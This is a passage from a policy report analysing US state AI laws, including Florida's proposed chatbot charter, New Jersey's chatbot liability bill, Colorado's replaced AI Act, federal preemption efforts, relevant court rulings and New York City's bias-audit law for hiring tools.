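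Roku paid no fine, and the settlement contained no finding of wrongdoing. Roku agreed to give parents more control over their children's streaming, with changes due across the country within twelve months. The Florida Attorney General announced an estimated engineering cost of $25 million. Families in Florida and elsewhere may gain a good deal. But most of that $25 million pays for better parental controls, which a more careful competitor would have paid for without a lawsuit. Another company could conclude that waiting adds only some legal fees and bad publicity. Florida also doesn't deserve all the credit for the changes, because Michigan had sued Roku over children's data that April.

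Florida's lawsuit against Netflix, filed on 9 September 2026, may be a second case. MediaPost's *Florida Accuses Netflix Of Privacy 'Bait-And-Switch'* describes it as a consumer protection suit, but Subscription Insider's *Florida Sues Netflix Over Data Use After Shift to Ads* lists three sections of the Digital Bill of Rights among its sources.

The Florida Attorney General has also announced a lawsuit against TikTok under a separate law that requires parental consent for some teenagers' social media accounts. That law is closer to SB 482's section on minors than the Digital Bill of Rights is. The TikTok and Roku cases together suggest that the office would have taken a serious interest in children's chatbots. A famous platform would probably have faced a higher risk of a lawsuit than we would estimate from the privacy figures.

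A small companion app would be a less attractive target for enforcement. SB 482 had no revenue threshold, so the department would have had far more companies to watch on top of its existing work. The Florida Senate's analysts warned that the bill might add to the department's workload.

### New Jersey's alternative

New Jersey legislators are considering a bill, A5607, that would make chatbot companies liable for injuries as well as for breaking specific rules. According to the official statement reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), the bill would treat a chatbot as a product in liability lawsuits and give its provider a duty to ensure that using it does not injure anyone. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that a provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. A committee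 approved the bill 5–1 with one abstention on 19 October 2026, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

The bill also imposes ordinary duties, such as not selling chat logs and assessing risks to users every month. Each violation would carry a $5,000 civil penalty, a tenth of Florida's maximum. But harmed users of any age could sue over certain provisions and recover the greater of their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

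A5607 is based on *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three advocacy groups. The model bill counts violations in a better way than Florida's text does. A user could claim $5,000 for each privacy violation but only $5,000 in total for all missing notices and similar failures, unless the actual damage was greater. So a bot that failed to identify itself every hour would not generate absurd totals. The model bill also declares that each such violation is itself an injury, presumably to stop companies from getting cases dismissed because nobody had suffered a loss.

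The liability rule would cover harms that a list of duties leaves out. If a chatbot encouraged a nineteen-year-old to harm himself, his family would have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but they would not need to find a section of the law about suicide or adults. Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to chargers that start fires and airbags that fail. A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of. Courts also would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a technology that changes every few months.

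NetChoice opposed a nearly identical Illinois bill, HB5044, saying it would create "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It wants providers to be liable only for negligence or fraud, and it objects that the bill doesn't define when a provider has caused an injury, especially if a user misuses the chatbot. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), reasonable care would indeed be no defence.

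NetChoice's criticism of the drafting is fair. Product liability normally requires a defect, so the maker of a sound kitchen knife is not liable just because someone gets cut. The model bill's liability clause does not mention a defect. A court might still require one, because the bill also places chatbots under product liability law, but the drafters could have added a sentence saying whether a defect is required.

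Strict liability could also make companies too cautious. A chatbot provider would owe damages for each user it injured but earn only a subscription fee from each user it helped. It might respond by ending any conversation about distress, including helpful ones. But causation is hard to prove when someone was already depressed, so companies might win many of these cases. If they did, the rule would deter them less than the bill's supporters hope, and NetChoice would be overestimating the danger to the industry.

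Some committee members also had doubts. Assemblyman Paul Kanitra, who abstained, compared the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire, and Pizarro reported that its geographic scope remained unclear. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent specified harms, but would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts. This exception is fairer to careful companies, but it brings back the argument over what is reasonable.

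None of this would help the rejected cashier. The model bill covers systems that simulate conversation and makes providers liable only for injuries to users, and she never used the program that scored her.

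## Whether a charter survives courts, Congress and later amendment

A penalty deters only if the law behind it is still in force when the state tries to collect. If a company thinks there is an even chance that a duty will disappear before anyone enforces it, the expected penalty halves, and the state has to enforce twice as often to deter the company. A court can strike down the duty, Congress can preempt it, or the state's own legislators can amend or repeal it.

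No court has ruled on Florida's charter or New York's, because neither became law. But courts ruled on many similar laws in 2025 and 2026. Most of these rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while a lawsuit continues. A judge who grants one usually thinks the challenger will probably win, but the challenger can still lose in the final decision.

### Required notices

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided the rule has a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California rule that made pregnancy centres tell clients about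 state-funded services, including abortion.

The notice "You are talking to an AI" fits the lenient test well because it is a plain fact about the company's own product. The hourly repetition in Florida's bill is easier to challenge. A company could argue that *Zauderer* was about advertising, and that interrupting a conversation every hour is a heavier burden than a line of small print. A court that agreed might strike down the repeated notices and keep the one at the start.

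Warnings about harm are more vulnerable to legal challenge. On 13 November 2026, the industry group NetChoice sued New York over a law that makes social media sites display state-written warnings (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). The warnings concern mental health, and a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). NetChoice is also fighting labels on login pages in Minnesota, where it argues that the state is turning companies into "mouthpieces" (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). These warnings are harder to defend as uncontroversial facts because researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A charter that made chatbots warn users about loneliness or dependence would face the same objection.

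New York's A3265 would also require companies to write and share impact assessments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California rule that made online services assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the rule forced companies to give opinions about speech. Assessing whether a hiring program scores women lower than men mostly involves counting, so the supermarket would have a weaker case for blocking it.

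### Parental consent

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that minors have free speech rights of their own and doubted that a state can keep ordinary speech from them until a parent agrees.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gave states more room to regulate. The Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The ruling may not extend to companion chatbots, because minors have no right to see the material covered by the Texas law, but most of what a chatbot writes to a teenager is lawful for her to read.

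Florida's SB 482 includes a duty to keep "material harmful to minors" from children. This duty is easier to defend because it covers only sexual material, which is close to what the Court approved in *Paxton*. The bill's requirement of parental consent for any companion chatbot account is more vulnerable to challenge, since it restricts a child's access to every conversation on the platform.

Lower courts disagree about such consent rules for social media:

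- The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, let the state enforce its social media law in November 2025 while a challenge continued. That law bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The majority thought it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.
- A federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s on 27 February 2026, less than two months after it took effect, according to Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*.
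- The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026, as ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reported. Ohio's law stops some platforms from opening accounts for under-16s without a parent's permission (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026)).
- Judge John Gerrard blocked Nebraska's age checks and consent rule the same month but kept a requirement that platforms give parents a dashboard to monitor a minor's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

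The Nebraska decision matters most for the father in Tampa. Under its reasoning, a Florida platform might not need his consent before opening his daughter's account, but it would still have to let him read her conversations. NetChoice has appealed the part it lost (MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026)). The Eleventh Circuit's decision is more favorable to Florida's charter, since a challenge to the charter would go to that court.

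The Ohio case may settle the disagreement. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), NetChoice is preparing to take the case to the Supreme Court and argues that the law restricts "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech". Techdirt, a technology site that opposes these laws, called the Sixth Circuit's ruling a product of "moral panic". It traced the ruling to *Paxton*, which it had expected courts to extend beyond pornography.

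Florida's charter has a weakness that the social media laws may not share. Courts apply strict scrutiny, the toughest test, to laws that depend on the topic of speech. SB 482 exempts video game characters only if they avoid mental health, self-harm and sexual material. A challenger could argue that the law therefore depends on what a character talks about. A drafter could avoid the problem by exempting all games or none, but the law would then cover too little or too much.

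### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These arguments depend on the First Amendment protecting what a chatbot writes. That question arose in Florida when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

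Conway left open whether a chatbot's speech is protected. Even if a program has no right to speak, its users may have a right to read its answers, and the engineers who shape those answers may have rights too. A state that assumes chatbots have no protection is taking a considerable risk.

Minnesota's law against "nudification" is now the main test for image generators. From 1 August 2026, it barred companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts not shown in the original photograph. The fine is up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image tool, sued on free speech grounds.

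In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the "nudification" ban. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that he postponed the First Amendment question and based his decision on the balance of harms. His order cited a study of the first 11 days after a social media site launched an AI editing tool. About 65 per cent of the images the study examined were photorealistic and sexualised, some 3 million in total, including roughly 23,000 of children.

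On 2 October the Eighth Circuit disagreed with Frank and put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The hold may be temporary, but it is a warning to anyone drafting a charter, because the court blocked the law even though all but one of Minnesota's legislators had voted for it and xAI did not dispute the state's interest in stopping such images. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought some of the wording went too far.

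Florida's listed right against altered sexual images avoids this kind of lawsuit because it imposes no new duty. Minnesota faced one within weeks of trying to stop the company that supplies the tool, although that approach would do much more for the classmate in the altered photograph.

### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but generally not Facebook. The law also overrides inconsistent state laws.

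Section 230's protection is a poor fit for a chatbot's own sentences. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the company that trained the chatbot seems at least partly responsible for what it writes. The counterargument is that the user supplies the prompt and other people wrote the training data, so the program merely rearranges their information. That might work when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, but it is much less convincing when the chatbot makes up a criminal accusation.

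No American court appears to have settled the question. Several cases about chatbot output have turned on other law:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The journalist hadn't believed it, the service had warned of errors, and the host could not show the necessary fault or any damage.
- In *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused the activist Robby Starbuck of sexual assault. She found that ordinary defamation precedents governed this early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
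- A Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, because the summaries were Google's own content, as Techdirt reported in July 2026. It applied German law, so the ruling has no authority over Section 230, but an American judge could find the reasoning persuasive.

Starbuck argues that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and his evidence is the chatbot's own output saying so. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this argument as a way to prove "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that public figures have to show. The evidence is weak because a chatbot that generates false claims about crimes can also generate a false account of its own programming. Adams let the argument stand only because the two sides had not yet exchanged evidence.

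Section 230 is a bigger obstacle when a charter makes platforms police what their users post. In August 2025 a federal judge in California relied on it to strike down a state law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive AI-made election content. A charter that ordered a social network to remove AI-made sexual images posted by its users would be vulnerable to the same challenge, but Florida's notice rule would be safe because it concerns the operator's own bot.

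On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company denied Section 230 protection generally cannot appeal at once. Techdirt explains that the court treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of all sizes will have to fight long cases before they can win. Meta can afford that, but a small forum may settle a bad claim because settling is cheaper. If a charter allows private lawsuits, the ruling makes even a doubtful claim more threatening, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

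### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. A company could argue that New York's testing rules would in effect regulate software written in Texas.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law for burdening interstate commerce. It upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Florida's and New York's charters treat local and outside companies alike and protect only their own residents, so they look fairly safe from such a challenge.

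The argument is stronger against rules on how companies train models, because a developer can't sensibly train one model for Florida and another for Georgia, whereas an operator can show its hourly notice only to Floridians. None of the rulings on AI and social media laws described above was based on interstate commerce, so the argument remains mostly a potential threat to AI charters.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

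On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. The order also called on the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

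None of this cancels a state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, whereas an executive order is an instruction to the president's own staff. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's campaign against each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. EPIC is right that a president can't erase these laws, but it goes slightly too far in saying the same of agencies. An agency's regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The administration's difficulty is finding a statute that gives any agency such authority over hiring programs or chatbots.

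The order also told officials to propose a federal law that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions would cover much of Florida's charter, including its rules for minors and its ban on buying AI from companies controlled by China. But they apply only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force can still sue over a child-safety law. The Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026), even though the state defends the ban partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material.

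In its legislative recommendations, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI, including rules on how companies develop it, while keeping general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. It also said states should not punish developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Such a limit would threaten A3265's clause on foreseeable misuse, and probably the criminal penalties that Florida's attorney general wants.

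The most detailed proposal in Congress is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, it would suspend some state laws for three years.

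GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering state laws related to AI development, which is narrower than the headline suggests. A rule that a supermarket must tell applicants about its scoring program concerns the use of AI, so it would probably survive. But companies would have an incentive to argue that almost any duty affects development, because a developer often has to change the model to help its customers comply.

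| Federal measure | Can it displace state law? | Charter clauses most at risk | Clauses probably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | No; it can lead to lawsuits and loss of grants | New York's tests for disparities; possibly disclosure rules | None for certain, since its exemptions do not bind the task force |
| March 2026 recommendations | Only if Congress enacts them | New York's duties on developers and its clause on misuse | General consumer law; many protections for children; rules on a state's own AI |
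| Draft Great American AI Act | Only if Congress enacts it, and then for three years | New York's testing and design duties, where they fall on developers | Florida's bot notices and parental controls; notices from employers |

Congress appears to have enacted none of this by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Obernolte–Trahan draft had a Democratic sponsor, but Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State laws have lasted partly because a compromise has to satisfy both people who want fewer rules and people who think the proposed federal rules are too weak.

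### Why the Florida House refused

A federal threat can stop a charter before any judge sees it. When Daniel Perez, then speaker of the Florida House, refused to take up the bill in April 2026, he pointed to Trump's executive order, according to the Miami Herald. The order could not legally stop Florida from passing a bill, and it exempted child safety, the subject that the bill's sponsor put first.

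The order may not have been Perez's main reason, though. He first cited procedure, telling the chamber that no member had filed a House bill on the subject before the session began. He was also in a long feud with Governor DeSantis, and the same morning he rejected the governor's vaccine proposal, which had nothing to do with federal AI policy. He might have refused the AI bill without the order, but the order at least gave a Republican speaker a respectable reason to turn down a popular bill from a Republican governor.

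Perez said his successor, Sam Garrison, would deal with AI if Congress did not. Congress has not, so Florida's new leaders can less easily justify inaction by saying they are waiting for Congress.

### One national rule or fifty

Opponents of state charters mainly complain that the laws are vague, that they differ from state to state, and that small firms can't afford to follow them.

Vagueness is a legal objection to a charter as well as a practical one, because a law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, but New York's requirement that systems be "safe and effective" is vague enough to invite a challenge, unlike Florida's hourly notice requirement.

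Differing state rules place a heavier burden on small companies than on large ones. In a made-up example, a lawyer charges $20,000 to check a product against each state's law, and 20 states have one. The total of $400,000 is trivial for Google but a fifth of the money of a start-up with $2 million. For many duties, though, a company can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI every hour also satisfies a state that requires a reminder every three hours. The problem is worst where definitions conflict or each state requires its own audit, and legislators could reduce it by copying one another's wording.

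The states reply that their laws cannot obstruct a national rule because none exists. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately. Many states would evidently welcome a federal standard. If Congress suspended state laws without writing an equivalent one, the rejected cashier would have no notice, no explanation and no date by which to expect them. The draft Great American AI Act only partly addresses the states' objection, because it provides for audits of the largest developers, while the cashier's complaint is about a supermarket.

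### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado abandoned a demanding law without losing in court. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in eight areas, including jobs, housing and healthcare. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. If the cashier had lived in Denver, the supermarket would have had to assess the risks of its program, tell her about the program, explain her rejection and offer an appeal.

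When Polis signed the law, he wrote to legislators that he was concerned about its effect on the technology industry, and he expected them to revise it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The Colorado Technology Association called it "vague and very broad". Local business groups were the most hostile, while IBM and Microsoft generally supported the law and asked for narrower wording. Consumer and labour groups defended it but wanted independent audits and fewer exemptions.

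Legislators failed to agree on a revision in spring 2025. They tried again in a special session that August, when companies and other organisations had roughly 150 lobbyists working on the subject, by Axios' count. One proposal would have let rejected applicants ask for a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. Another would have reduced companies' duties. Legislators passed neither and instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

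The delay gave opponents more time. In his December 2025 order, Trump singled out the Colorado law and said it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, 47 days before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional or any company had been required to obey it.

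| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Run a risk management programme | Required | Removed |
| Carry out impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Required within 90 days | Removed |
| Tell people that a system is in use | Required | Kept in revised form |
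| Explain a decision against someone | Required | Kept in revised form |
| Let people correct data and ask for human review | Required | Kept in revised form |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

It is hard to divide responsibility for the weaker law between local business and Washington. Polis and the technology associations had wanted changes since 2024, well before the executive order or the lawsuit, so the law would probably have been weakened anyway. Federal pressure may explain why legislators agreed in May 2026 after failing twice in 2025. That pressure continued after they agreed. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a federal proposal that still named the repealed Colorado law.

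Colorado's revision kept the notices that an affected person would see but dropped internal testing, the reverse of what the 2025 White House memo did to the federal government's own AI rules. From January 2027, a rejected applicant in Denver should learn that a program was involved, get an explanation, and be able to ask a person to review the decision. But no one will have to check beforehand whether the program treats women worse than men. A woman who suspects that it does will have to prove it under ordinary discrimination law, without the assessments that the 2024 act would have required companies to write.

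Losing the assessment was a real loss, but the explanation and review may still help more people than an assessment would have, since most rejected applicants want to know why they were rejected and whether someone made a mistake. They will get that help only if the new law lasts, and Colorado's legislature could change it early, because its next regular session opens the month the law takes effect.

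## Whether employers and agencies comply with similar duties

Employers in Colorado need not tell applicants about scoring programs until January 2027, but employers in New York City have had a similar duty since 5 July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its duties resemble parts of New York State's A3265, so employers' response to it is the best available indication of how they would respond to such a charter. Few employers have visibly complied, but nobody can say how many of the others have broken the law.

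### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties:

- Hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity.
- Post a summary of the latest results in a clear and conspicuous place on the company's website.
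- Tell candidates about the tool, what it assesses, and how to ask for a different selection process.

An employer can refuse a request for a different process unless another law, such as disability law, requires one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 in penalties per violation per day. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law.

Under the department's rules, a program counts as a tool under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Suppose the supermarket that rejected the would-be cashier were in Queens. It would have to get the program audited and notify applicants if the manager gave scores slightly more weight than interviews, but not if the manager weighted them equally. Applicants could not tell from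 outside which weighting the manager used.

### How an audit measures bias

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. In a made-up example, 600 men and 400 women apply to the supermarket, and the program advances 240 of the men and 120 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 240 ÷ 600 = 0.40
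- Women's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30
- Women's impact ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The supermarket could publish the 0.75, keep using the program and comply fully with this law, although publishing it would give the cashier some evidence for a lawsuit under a different law.

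Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of those are men and 30 are women, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews, and the ratio is about 0.43.

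### What job seekers could find

Wright and colleagues carried out the main study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), a few months after the law took effect. Their list combined recent employers of Cornell University graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and some employers from a pilot search. Removing employers far from New York left 511, from which they drew a random sample of 391.

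The searchers were 155 Cornell students with an hour's training. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages and recording anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then checked what the students had recorded and discarded anything that was neither. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers and found two more audits that way.

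| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

The sample overrepresents employers of graduates, so it is weak evidence about supermarkets. Including employers from the pilot search may have raised the count of audits, because that search had looked for companies with audits. The count of notices is probably too low, because an employer may lawfully email the notice after someone applies, and the students did not apply for jobs. The count of audits is more reliable because the law requires employers to post the audit summary on their websites.

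Posting a document also did little good if applicants couldn't find it. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit may be lawful

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so it is a mistake to conclude that 95 per cent of them broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, encourages this mistake by describing all 391 as "covered employers". Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. They give seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the law treats them very differently.

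| Why searchers found nothing | Would this be lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | Yes |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | No |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Not if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | No |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Yes, but the audit summary must still be online |
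| It posted the document somewhere obscure | Probably not, for the audit summary |

The same count could therefore reflect very different compliance rates. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had audits. The compliance rate would be 100 per cent if only those 14 used covered tools, but about 10 per cent if half of the 267 did.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That change was lawful and was an effect of the law, but the company's recruiters may be no fairer than its software.

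Some employers seem to be hiding audit results. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reasons are unknown, but an employer's lawyers could well advise secrecy, because one continuing violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad ratio could support a much more expensive discrimination case. The interviews do not show how common withholding is.

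### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first sixteen months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports.

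Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while in the earlier study by Wright and colleagues only nine of 386 ratios were that low. These findings can both be true because one audit contains many ratios, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If each audit reports 15 ratios and each ratio independently has a 5 per cent chance of being low, more than half of the audits will contain a low one. The 53 per cent figure also shows that employers do not hide every unfavourable result.

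The larger problem is missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 100 more people had applied to the supermarket without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the program rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 120 ÷ 500, or 0.24, and their impact ratio to 0.60. If the program advanced all 100 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed enough information and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

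The law also lets employers that use the same tool combine their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may use test data where real data are scarce, as about 16 per cent of the reports did, and at least one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

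Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect, from the population figures in some audits, that the data came from outside New York. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they call for audits to use data from the past year's hiring in the city. They run an audit firm that sells audit software, and Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, so none of them is a neutral observer. But Gerchick's team published its data and code, so anyone can check the figures.

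Most of these practices are legal. The supermarket could post an audit every year without revealing anything about how the program treats women who apply to its own shops.

The Barcelona study shows that an overall figure can hide gaps in particular kinds of jobs. Women were 51.5 per cent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their ratio was 0.758 in shortlists for full-time jobs and 0.786 in shortlists for jobs with mid-range salaries. *Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared the system. That is a little unfair, because an audit under the New York rules measures what the tool does, which might have included the shortlists. But the rules also allow auditors to pool different kinds of jobs, which could hide these gaps.

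### When the vendor holds the information

Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer, although most employers rent their software from a vendor. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how this can hinder an audit. One vendor's program may extract information from CVs, another's may rank the applicants, and the employer then chooses a cut-off. The employer cannot inspect either program, and the vendors do not see how the employer uses the results. A job site may hold applicant data that the auditor needs but have no duty to share it, and a vendor can refuse to take part in the audit by citing trade secrets.

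Bias can also build up across the stages. Suppose the first program passes women at 0.90 times the rate of men, and the second passes the remaining women at 0.88 times the rate of the remaining men. Each vendor can truthfully advertise a ratio above the 0.8 threshold, but the combined ratio is 0.90 × 0.88, or 0.79, which falls below it. If the cashier complained, each vendor could point to its own good result. The employer could change the cut-off but not the programs.

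Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed laws and earlier research and took no new measurements, so they explain how split responsibility can defeat an audit but not how often it does. Auditors' complaints about difficulty getting data suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

One remedy would be to give auditors direct access. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor should at least be able to submit test cases and see how the system responds. An auditor could then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The vendor would not have to reveal its code, but it would have to cooperate, which Local Law 144 does not require. New York's A3265 is better in this respect because several of its duties fall on developers as well as deployers.

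### How the city enforced the law

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

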